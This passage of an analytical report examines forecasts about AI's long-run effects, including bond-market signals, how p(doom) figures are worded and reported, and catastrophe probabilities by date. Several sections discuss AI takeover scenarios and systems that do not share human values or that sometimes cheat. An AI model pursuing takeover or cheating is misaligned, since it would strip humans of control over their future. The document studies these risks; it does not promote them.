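If investors would want a 2% yield when an extreme future was impossible, a yield of 3% implies a 26% chance of one, which leaves 74% for the middle. But if they would want 3% anyway, because they expect decent growth or governments are borrowing heavily, the implied chance is zero, and if they would accept 1%, it is 45%. Economists can't measure this baseline to within a percentage point, so the yield is some evidence against very high probabilities of an extreme future but is little help in telling a 5% chance from a 30% chance.

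### Objections and replies

Chow and colleagues argue that it needn't matter that most traders and savers don't spend their time thinking about superintelligence, as long as financial markets look ahead. A fund that expects AI to raise interest rates can bet against long-term bonds. If the yield on a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years rises from 3% to 4%, its price falls by about a quarter.

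The bet is risky, because yields could fall for years first, and the fund's lenders might demand their money back before it was proved right. Someone who expects extinction also has little use for the winnings. But the fund can profit before AGI or the end of the world arrives, as soon as enough other investors change their minds, and the market for US government bonds is far deeper than the play-money markets on Manifold. Long-term real yields have risen since January 2023, so a bet against long-term bonds then would have got the direction right, though yields didn't necessarily rise because of AI.

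A more serious problem is that frightening intermediate futures push rates down. People who fear losing their jobs want to save more. Take the example above, with θ at 1, and suppose investors see a 20% chance of an extreme future, a 20% chance that their own consumption will be half of what it would otherwise have been, and a 60% chance of a normal future. A dollar is worth nothing to them in the extreme future, twice the normal amount in the bad one and the normal amount otherwise:

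0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1

The two effects cancel exactly, and the yield stays at 2%. Rates could therefore be low even if there is a substantial chance of utopia or extinction. This kind of effect can be strong. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth is about 7%, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because the future is so risky.

Interest rates also depend on who receives the gains. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe rate falls to near zero. The benefits go mostly to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages may become poorer, and their demand for safe savings keeps rates low. In an earlier paper by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates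 instead rise before the technology arrives. Whether rates rise or fall seems to depend on details that nobody can yet observe.

Even shared abundance might not make money less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, a rich person might want money in 2050 more than today. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could have this effect, and that rates might not rise if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours and everyone's income grew equally. Both exceptions apply only to abundance, so low rates would still be evidence against a high expected risk of extinction.

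High rates are also ambiguous. Companies building data centres compete with other borrowers for savings, which can raise rates even if AI turns out to be no more than a useful product. A rise caused by that investment wouldn't mean investors had become more worried about extinction or more hopeful of utopia.

### How bonds respond to new AI models

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, some economists look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model. If AI progress made investors expect either a utopian or a catastrophic future, yields should have risen. They fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower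 for about six weeks.

To check whether this was luck, the researchers drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around them. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, changes as large as the real ones would occur by chance about 4% of the time within 15 trading days of a release, and 13% of the time within 30. Yields fell mainly around the 17 release dates when the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved earlier, and didn't change significantly around the other 13.

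In the simple model behind the interest-rate argument, each release made investors expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme future. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the yearly chance of an extreme future would have had to fall by 0.098 percentage points per release, or 2.93 points over all 30. Investors would therefore have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or 59% over 30 years. It is hard to believe that bond investors thought the chance was that high before ChatGPT came out. Andrews and Farboodi also doubt the simple model because the relative prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds changed too, which wouldn't happen if only the chance of an extreme future had moved.

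Other explanations fit better with good news about AI. Rich shareholders may save much of their gains, or investors may expect faster growth to make government debt safer. The price of insurance against a US government default didn't change much around the releases, which counts somewhat against the debt explanation. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. That would make sense if investors expect downloadable models to spread the gains more widely, though about 30 releases is a small sample to split into groups.

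The events are therefore better evidence that investors take AI's effects on the whole economy seriously than that they expect any particular future.

### Why long-term rates rose in 2026

The nominal 30-year US Treasury yield rose from 4.63% in late February 2026 to 5.66% in early October, and was down to 5.30% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that most of the rise in 10-year yields up to September was in real yields, which are the ones that matter for the argument about AI.

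Analysts disagree about AI's role in the recent rise in long-term yields. Robertson reports that many investors blame borrowing by governments and technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, twice as much as in all of 2025. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the rise to AI, but mostly because investors expect faster growth. The strategists consider inflation and government deficits more important.

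Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", studied the longer rise since 2020 in the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. The natural rate rose by about one percentage point overall, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government budgets explained only about 20% of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their AI result doesn't independently confirm Andrews and Farboodi's, because it relies on release dates from the same line of research.

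Even if ING is right, the rise is consistent with different probabilities of an intermediate future. A fifth of the increase between February and October is about 0.2 percentage points. In the simple model, investors could have raised the chance of an extreme future within 30 years from zero to about 6%, or they could equally have ruled out both extremes and decided that people's consumption would grow by 1.2% a year instead of 1%.

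## What a headline probability of doom leaves out

A headline doom probability, or p(doom), is one person's stated belief about AI. These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that AI could kill everyone and gave a probability.

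Some people who give a probability of doom mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. Few in either group describe what they expect if doom doesn't happen.

### Three numbers in their original wording

| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Deadline | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Things go "really, really well" |
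| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | No description |
| Neel Nanda, research scientist at Google DeepMind, September 2026 | At least 10% | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | No description reported |

When Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios asked Amodei for his p(doom), Amodei said he hated the term but gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Other writers have since made his answer more specific. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard of AI-made forecasts, it wrote that Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It linked to the Axios report, where his answer mentions neither extinction nor a date. Windows Central described the figure as the chance of AI "dooming us all". TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives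 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* interpreted the figure more broadly, as covering threats to the systems society depends on and badly misused AI as well as existential risks.

Axios added to the confusion by explaining p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Three months earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) had listed Amodei's earlier estimate of 10% to 25% under the same definition. The paraphrases may be close to what Amodei meant if he understood the question that way, but he seems to have had a broad category in mind for years. In 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, he guessed that things would go really well but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong.

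Redwood Research guessed that an AI takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. If that guess were right and Amodei's bad outcomes were all takeovers, his 25% estimate would include only about a 6% chance of extinction.

Unlike most people who give a probability of doom, Amodei has also described the remaining probability. His two figures add up to 100%, which, taken literally, leaves nothing for intermediate futures. He probably didn't mean that, since he has also told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level office jobs. Either his good future includes hardship for many people, or he left out intermediate futures to keep his answer short.

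Hubinger's post is clearer, since it gives an outcome and a deadline, around September 2036. Coxon's post gave an earlier deadline, claiming that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which usually means about 2030. Hubinger began his reply by saying Coxon was correct, so readers could easily confuse the two dates. FOX LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes both posts, so the difference is visible. But Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opens with a warning from three researchers about "this decade", and The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) uses both "within the decade" and "within the next decade". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), by the data journalist Amanda Shendruk, quotes Hubinger correctly but a few lines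 later describes his figure as the chance of destruction by 2030.

If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over the decade would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% by September 2036. Hubinger's expectations about timing are less clear. According to GDN Online, he considered the risk from existing models low but worried that AI might soon start improving itself.

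Nanda called his own figure "ridiculously high" in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. The Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, gives no time frame for it, so someone could hold the same figure and still think the next twenty years fairly safe.

Hubinger said "more than" 10% and Nanda "at least" 10%, so their estimates leave at most 90% for other outcomes. Those outcomes could include almost anything humanity survives, including a permanent loss of control.

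### Two people who both say 20%

Suppose two researchers, Ines and Tom, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Ines thinks that if AI doesn't kill a large share of humanity, it will probably cure most diseases and end poverty. Tom expects better software, more fraud and a weak job market in that case.

| | Catastrophic | Intermediate | Utopian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 20% | 10% | 70% |
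| Tom | 20% | 75% | 5% |

Their government then proposes to slow AI development. Both researchers think this would halve the chances of catastrophe and utopia, with the lost probability going to intermediate futures. Ines would then put 10% on catastrophe, 55% on intermediate futures and 35% on utopia. Tom would put 10%, 87.5% and 2.5% on the same outcomes.

Suppose both score a catastrophe at 0, an intermediate future at 50 and a utopian one at 100. The policy lowers Ines's average score from 75 to 62.5 and raises Tom's from 42.5 to 46.25. So she should oppose the policy and he should support it, although they agree on the chance of doom and what the policy would do.

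Their decisions also depend on how good they think an intermediate future would be. If both scored it at 90, the policy would raise Ines's average from 79 to 84.5, and she would support it too.

### Christiano's 2023 breakdown

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. In 2023, he published separate probabilities for several bad outcomes because people had been misreading figures he gave on a podcast.

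Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. By takeover he meant a world governed by AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people. Systems that humans build accounted for 15 points, and smarter systems that those AIs build later accounted for 7. He put the chance that most humans die at 20%, with 11 points due to takeover and 9 to other causes, such as a more destructive war. He gave another 15% chance that humanity would ruin its prospects in some other way, for example by creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during a period of very fast change.

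These figures can be rearranged into a list without overlaps, using subtraction to find the second and last rows.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive | 11% |
| Most humans die for another reason | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

These numbers can safely be subtracted from one another because they all come from one person. The deadline is ten years after the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, so the figures don't include the chance that such AI never arrives.

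Christiano's p(doom) could therefore be 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on the question. One reader with an estimate of 80% to 90% had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%, and was surprised that their estimates were not so far apart.

Christiano's estimates leave 80% for intermediate and utopian futures if only the death of most humans counts as catastrophic, and 54% if any irreversible damage does. He didn't divide the 54% between the two, so even this careful breakdown doesn't give a probability for intermediate futures.

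The figures also depend on the assumption that people will try to prevent a takeover. Christiano thought the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over might be about 50%, instead of 15%, if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He warned readers to treat all his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days.

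### What Christiano has said since

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September 2026 and has since given several more estimates.

| Date in 2026 | Probability | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4% | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year |
| 9 September | 15% | The same | Three years |
| 10 November | Maybe 20% | AI misalignment stops people living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage | One year |
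| 10 November | About 50% | AI takeover, if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can | None reported |
| 16 November | Closer to 10% than to 1% | AI takeover | One year |

The September figures come from a footnote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). They imply that Christiano expected the annual risk to grow, because a steady 4% a year would add up to only 11.5% over three years. In the main text, he warns that "most people could die" if humans permanently lose control of a superintelligent system, but he doesn't say how likely that outcome is. Chivers (2026) nevertheless covered the statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

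The two figures from 10 November come from a public lecture in Toronto. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes them accurately but begins by suggesting that a coin toss may be the best odds available over the next year or so. Christiano's coin flip applied only to the fastest path, so it was closer to the worst odds he had in mind. The 20% also covers collateral damage, not just a takeover. That damage could be a long failure of power and payment systems that people eventually repair, which would be an intermediate outcome.

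*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. This can be true even if the probability is below 50%, because an AI accident only needs to be more likely than any other single cause, such as heart disease or cancer.

On a podcast six days after the lecture, he described the risk of takeover over the next year as more like 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he explained his change of view by pointing to hundreds of recent mathematical results by AI systems. The size of the change is uncertain because the September estimate of 4% was already closer in ratio to 10% (2.5 times larger) than to 1% (four times smaller).

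These figures can't be compared directly with the 22% from 2023, because their deadlines run from today rather than from the arrival of very powerful AI. A rough conversion is possible using Christiano's estimate, also from the podcast, of about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. If nearly all the takeover risk lies in worlds where superintelligence arrives, a 10% risk overall means a 30% risk in those worlds. That would be higher than in 2023, but superintelligence is a more demanding condition than AI that makes human labour obsolete.

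### Other attempts to divide the rest

Another researcher responded to the 2023 breakdown with a division that leaves room for surprises. This researcher thought it 60% likely that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world, assuming that one of the two happened. They also allowed a 10% chance that misuse, such as AI-designed weapons, would ruin the future. Finally, they set aside a third of the total probability for outcomes that fit none of these categories. The chance that things turn out fine is then:

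⅔ × 60% × 90% = 36%

The forecaster assigns 31% to doom and 33% to the unknown category. "Fine" could mean anything from tolerable to utopian, and the unknown category probably includes many mixed worlds. The size of that category also makes the difference between a 10% and a 20% p(doom) seem less important, because the forecaster puts much more probability than that on outcomes they can't describe.

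A doom figure can also include intermediate futures because of how the question is worded. In *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely it was that the future would have drastically less value than it could have had. In one question the cause was too little technical safety research, and in the other it was AI systems that didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers from the 44 people who responded were 20% and 30%, respectively.

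One respondent, who answered 20% to both questions, found the wording confusing because it could describe either a ruined world or a future far better than the present that might have been better still. The respondent tried to choose an answer between the two readings. Another answered 50% to the second question but noted that this included worlds where nobody ever develops sufficiently advanced AI. On a narrower reading, their answer would have been about 15%. More than two thirds of that person's "existential risk" therefore seems to come from futures that most people would call disappointing.

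### MacAskill's argument that survival isn't enough

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this shortfall deserves more attention. His "Better Futures" essays (2025), some written with Fin Moorhouse, argue that humanity could survive, avoid any obvious disaster and still achieve only a small fraction of what was possible.

The basic model multiplies the chance that humanity survives by the average value of the futures in which it does, measured against the best feasible future. Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are worth 10% of the best on average. The expected value is then 8%. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

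The 10% is a judgement, and the argument for a low figure is that a near-best future requires society to get many things right at once, such as how it treats digital minds, how it shares out the resources of space and what kinds of lives it creates. A serious mistake about any one of them could lose most of the value. If the value of the future is the product of ten such factors and society scores 80% on each, it achieves 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value.

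The low figure depends heavily on multiplying the factors. If they were added instead, a society that scored 80% on each would get 80% of the possible value. Someone who thinks value levels off once everyone has an excellent life could also reject the low figure, because on that view a civilisation confined to one planet might come close to the best possible future.

Another reply is that, with better information and advice from AI, people might come to agree on what matters and act on it. Even if they don't agree, groups with different values could trade. If one group cared mostly about nature on Earth and another about filling distant galaxies with happy beings, both could get nearly everything they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse take these replies seriously but doubt that they are enough, partly because people may discover moral truths and not be motivated to act on them, and some groups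 could gain by making threats instead of offering trades.

The argument greatly raises the intermediate share only if "utopian" means close to the best feasible future, because nearly all the futures in which humanity survives would then fall short. The 10% is an average value, not a probability, so it could mean that every surviving future is worth 10% of the best, or that one in ten is nearly perfect and the rest are nearly worthless. The intermediate share would be very different in these two cases.

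### Several AI powers and partly aligned systems

No survey or forecasting tournament appears to have published an estimate of the chance that several AI powers will coexist in the long run instead of one becoming dominant. Scenario writers often use this question to distinguish their scenarios, but they don't give probabilities for the answers.

One difficulty is deciding what counts as a power. Three American companies under close government control might be three powers or one. The number of powers could also change, since a world with five competitors in 2030 might have a single leader by 2035. A resolvable question might be whether any one country or company will control more than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2040.

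Christiano's recent comments include evidence both for and against one AI company gaining a lasting lead. In his statement on joining the board, he argues that once AI fully automates AI research, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since researchers invented the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. A company that automated its research a few months before its rivals could pull far ahead. But according to Constantin, Christiano also thinks security at AI companies is too weak to stop theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If rivals can steal the methods, a lead is much harder to keep. We can't turn either point into a probability unless we know how much computing power the rivals would have.

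A few people have given estimates that come close to a probability for partly aligned systems. Christiano's 2023 figures imply an 11% chance of a takeover that most humans survive, and he thought they would survive mainly because the AIs cared about them a little. The researcher who reserved a third of the probability for surprises pictured many humans living reasonable lives in about half of takeovers. A very pessimistic respondent to Bensinger's survey answered 98% and 96%, and explained the gap as the remote chance of deliberately saving a small part of the future's value without full alignment.

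All these estimates concern AIs that are already in charge or a future that is already mostly lost. None covers the more ordinary partial alignment, in which AI systems remain under human control and usually do what people want, but sometimes cheat or misunderstand. No one seems to have published a probability that this situation will last, although it may be the most natural picture of an intermediate future.

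### Whether the numbers mean anything

Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and shares the objection that forecasters have no similar past events to learn from. She thinks averaging experts' answers merely combines baseless numbers, and that people trust the result because of the experts' reputations. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, agrees that any such probability is a wild guess.

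Shendruk is right that no observed frequency supports these figures, but she goes too far in concluding that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's. She relies partly on Grace and colleagues' admission that AI researchers often forecast badly. That is a good reason to distrust the researchers' numbers, but they may still forecast better than people who know nothing about AI. Averaging their forecasts can also help if they have different evidence and make different mistakes. It doesn't correct mistakes they all share, which may well be common on a subject with no track record.

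She also worries that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing. The AI Incident Database, which relies on submitted reports, has more than 1,600 entries, including a self-driving car that struck a child and a deepfake scam that cost an 86-year-old woman nearly $1 million. A p(doom) estimate, whether 5% or 50%, doesn't measure such harms, which could become far more common even if humanity never comes near extinction.

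Harford instead questions what the forecasts are for, and suggests that many serve as small talk, or as ways to get attention or build a reputation. He also notes that Tetlock's remedy of setting a deadline and waiting is unsatisfactory when the outcome is everyone's death.

The best defence of stating a number is that it makes a belief clearer, which is a more modest claim than critics assume. Christiano said that he gave his figures to state his beliefs and show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model capable of producing precise or stable estimates. He also wrote of a "meaningful risk" in the very near term, which a reader could take to mean one in a thousand or one in three. His footnote puts that risk at about 4% over one year and 15% over three, so the reader can check whether his other statements are consistent with those figures.

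People who refuse to give a number still have to judge the risk. A regulator who decides that a new model is safe enough to release has in effect judged the risk to be below some level, even if nobody writes that level down. A stated figure at least gives other people something specific to dispute.

This defence works for a number given as a report of someone's belief. Listeners often treat the number as evidence about the world, which the defence doesn't justify. According to Axios, people inside an AI company may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety warning of the kind that would ground an aircraft. Both readings could be reasonable, because a large chance that nobody understands the risk is a reason for caution.

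Even an accurate probability of doom might not be much use. Harford recounts a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether mainframes would supply it, or laptops and games consoles. Their forecast could have been exactly right and still have left the company unprepared. A government that somehow knew the true p(doom) was 10% would be similarly unprepared for unemployment, surveillance or fraud, because planning for them depends on what happens in the other 90% of cases.

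## How the intermediate share changes with the date

Someone who is sure that AI will eventually lead to either disaster or utopia can still see a 95% chance that the world in 2030 will be somewhere in between. AI probably has to become more capable before either extreme can happen, and its effects then have to reach most of the world. A near date leaves little time for that. Utopia also has to last, and nobody in 2030 could tell whether very good conditions that began a few years earlier would be permanent.

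A high intermediate share for a given date could describe a world that is still heading for one extreme or the other, or one that has settled in between and will stay there. A forecast for a single date doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Two outcomes that cannot be reversed

Suppose that each year brings a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe and a 0.5% chance of utopia, and that neither can be undone. A world that is intermediate at the start of a year then has a 99% chance of still being intermediate at the end, so:

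intermediate share after t years = 0.99^t

The intermediate share is about 90% after 10 years, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Catastrophe and utopia each account for half of the rest. Every world in this model eventually reaches one of these extremes, so the intermediate share consists only of worlds that haven't reached one yet.

Constant yearly chances are a strong assumption, because the chances could fall if people learn to control AI reliably or if the race to build it ends. The table compares the constant version with three others.

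| Yearly chances | After 10 years | After 50 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% for each extreme, for ever | 90% | 61% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| The same for 30 years, then a tenth as high | 90% | 73% | 69% | 28% |
| The same for 30 years, then zero | 90% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.5% for each extreme and 0.5% for a permanent middling state | 91% | 65% | 48% | 33% |

The four versions are almost identical at ten years, so a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of an intermediate world at that date could hold any of these views. If the yearly chances of reaching an extreme drop to zero after 30 years, 74 of those 90 percentage points represent worlds that will stay intermediate permanently, and the other 16 represent worlds that will reach an extreme between years 10 and 30.

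The risk of catastrophe could also end while utopia remains possible. If the yearly chance of catastrophe dropped to zero after 30 years and the yearly chance of utopia stayed at 0.5%, the intermediate share would be 52% after 100 years and would keep falling. The catastrophe share would stay at 13% from year 30 on, so the utopia share would rise by as much as the intermediate share fell.

The forecasts for Aaronson and Barak's five worlds allow a rough comparison with the constant version. The Metaculus crowd gave the three intermediate worlds a combined 64% by 2050. If the yearly chance of leaving the middle stayed the same after that, only about 10% would remain by 2150. Manifold's markets, which use the 2150 date, imply an intermediate share of 50% to 57%. The traders may expect the yearly chance of leaving to fall, but they are a different crowd from Metaculus's, and many of them may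 have given little thought to the date.

### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

Several groups have forecast the chance of an AI catastrophe for the same three dates, using the 10% death threshold. The table gives the tournament medians from Hadshar, along with the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for LEAP's experts and AIRO's models. It also includes the tournament superforecasters' medians for catastrophes from nuclear weapons and from natural causes, such as asteroid impacts.

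The last three columns turn these totals into an average yearly risk, assuming that no catastrophe has happened earlier:

yearly risk = 1 − [(1 − later forecast) ÷ (1 − earlier forecast)]^(1/years between them)

For LEAP between 2030 and 2050, the annual rate is 1 − (98% ÷ 99.7%)^(1/20), or about 0.086%. This assumes each deadline falls at the end of its year.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Yearly risk to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
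|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.0012% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Tournament AI experts, AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.043% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| LEAP experts, AI | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.066% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| AIRO's models, AI | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| Tournament superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.061% | 0.067% | 0.045% |
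| Tournament superforecasters, natural causes | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.00032% | 0.00062% | 0.0007% |

Subtracting LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe from 100% leaves a 99.7% chance of an intermediate or utopian future in 2030, 98% in 2050 and 95% in 2100. None of these groups forecast utopia for the same dates.

In all four sets of AI forecasts, the yearly risk is highest between 2031 and 2050. The tournament superforecasters' estimate of it rises about thirtyfold after 2030, while their estimate of the yearly risk from nuclear weapons barely changes. This makes sense because nuclear weapons that could kill a tenth of humanity already exist, while AI that could do so may not exist yet. A model that holds the yearly chances constant therefore makes the intermediate share shrink too quickly in the first few years.

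Each group puts more than half of this century's risk of catastrophe after 2050, although the yearly risk in its forecast is lower by then. For LEAP's experts the share is 60%, so a forecast that stops at 2050 would miss most of the risk they expect by 2100.

The yearly risk falls by between a fifth and a half after 2050. Forecasters might expect a dangerous period to pass, or they might just find it hard to adjust small probabilities for longer periods. That difficulty could also explain why the superforecasters' yearly risk from nuclear weapons falls by a third at the same point, and why their yearly risk from natural causes doubles after 2030, although there is no reason to expect asteroids to become more common. Rounding could also produce changes of this size. If LEAP's median for 2100 had been 6% instead of 5%, its yearly risk would hardly have fallen at all.

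Uncertainty alone can also make the average risk fall over time. A forecaster might be 90% sure that AI is harmless, and otherwise expect a constant 3% risk of catastrophe every year. Her overall estimate of the risk is then 0.3% in the first year. After 50 years without a catastrophe, she should be much more confident that AI is harmless, and her estimate of the yearly risk falls to about 0.07%, even though AI has not become any safer.

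These forecasts cover whether a catastrophe has happened by a given date, not what the world is like on that date. A world that lost a billion people in 2040 and had recovered by 2100 counts as catastrophic in the table, even though life there might be ordinary again.

The timing looks different for human extinction, which really is irreversible. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' medians for extinction caused by AI as 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100. These imply a yearly risk nearly five times as high after 2050 as between 2030 and 2050, so the superforecasters don't seem to think the danger will have passed by mid-century. The AI experts' medians are 0.02%, 1.1% and 3%, which imply that the yearly risk falls by about a quarter after 2050.

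Faster AI progress makes the risk come sooner. LEAP's experts gave separate forecasts for each scenario. With slow progress, the median risk is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, it is 1%, 5% and 10%, which is more than twelve times as high by 2030 but only five times as high by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the yearly risk is about 0.2% until 2050 and then roughly halves.

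Choosing an earlier date raises the intermediate share much less when less harm is enough to count as a catastrophe. LEAP's experts think an AI event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion is more likely than not by 2050. If one happens, they estimate a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035.

Even a very small annual risk adds up if it persists. If the tournament superforecasters' late-century rate of 0.028% a year continued, the chance of an AI catastrophe would reach about 25% by 3023.

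### Sceptics and worried experts over a thousand years

One study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, did collect forecasts that far ahead. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, and the typical sceptic put in 80 hours. The study reports these medians.

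| | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Bad outcome from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Bad outcome between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Bad outcome between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| No bad outcome in the next 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

Existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control to AI didn't count if both stayed above those levels. One worried expert lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers of that kind.

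An outcome counted as bad if AI caused extinction (through misuse, intentionally or by accident), cut the population to less than half its 2023 level, or brought well-being in the median country below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median country in 2020–2022 was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

The disagreement over the full 1,000 years may be even smaller than the last row suggests. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to nearly 40%, not 30%, although medians for separate periods needn't add up to the median for the whole.

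The gap in percentage points between the two groups is narrower because the period is longer. Before 2100, the wider definition reduces the ratio between the groups from about 170 to less than 5, but it increases the gap from 20 points to 27. The gap shrinks to 10 points only when the period is extended to 1,000 years.

The worried experts' figures imply a yearly risk of 0.56% before 2100, 0.05% in the following century and 0.002% after that, which resembles the version of the model in which a dangerous period ends. The sceptics' yearly risk is 0.10% before 2100, rises to 0.14% in the next century and then falls to 0.03%. A deadline of 2100 therefore comes after nearly all the danger that the worried experts expect, but before most of the danger that the sceptics expect.

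The 2022 tournament produced a similar pattern. In a follow-up survey on the probability of human extinction if AGI arrives by 2070, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200. The AI experts' median rose less, from 6% to 7%.

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried experts' median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Three sceptics answered "never". Some respondents did not consider this displacement bad.

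The sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that still required people, slow progress in robotics, and decisions not to use powerful AI widely. They also tended to assume that the world changes slowly, whereas the worried experts thought of the many animals that died out after humans arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues report that, as well as dates, the groups disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

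The study is too small to represent sceptics or worried experts in general, and the organisers recruited people because they disagreed. Many participants also said they had little confidence in forecasts for the distant future. But the figures do show that someone can appear unconcerned about AI in a survey that stops at 2100 and still expect a good deal of trouble later.

The participants also divided up the possibilities for 2100, which gives a rough intermediate share. In the table, "powerful AI" means AI that passes the 95% threshold. The extinction and lowest well-being figures are sums of medians for different causes.

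| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction | 0.06% | 15.5% |
| AI cuts the population by more than half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being above 8 | 13.5% | 38% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being from 4 to 8 | 25.5% | 10% |
| Powerful AI in use, well-being below 4 | 6.5% | 3% |
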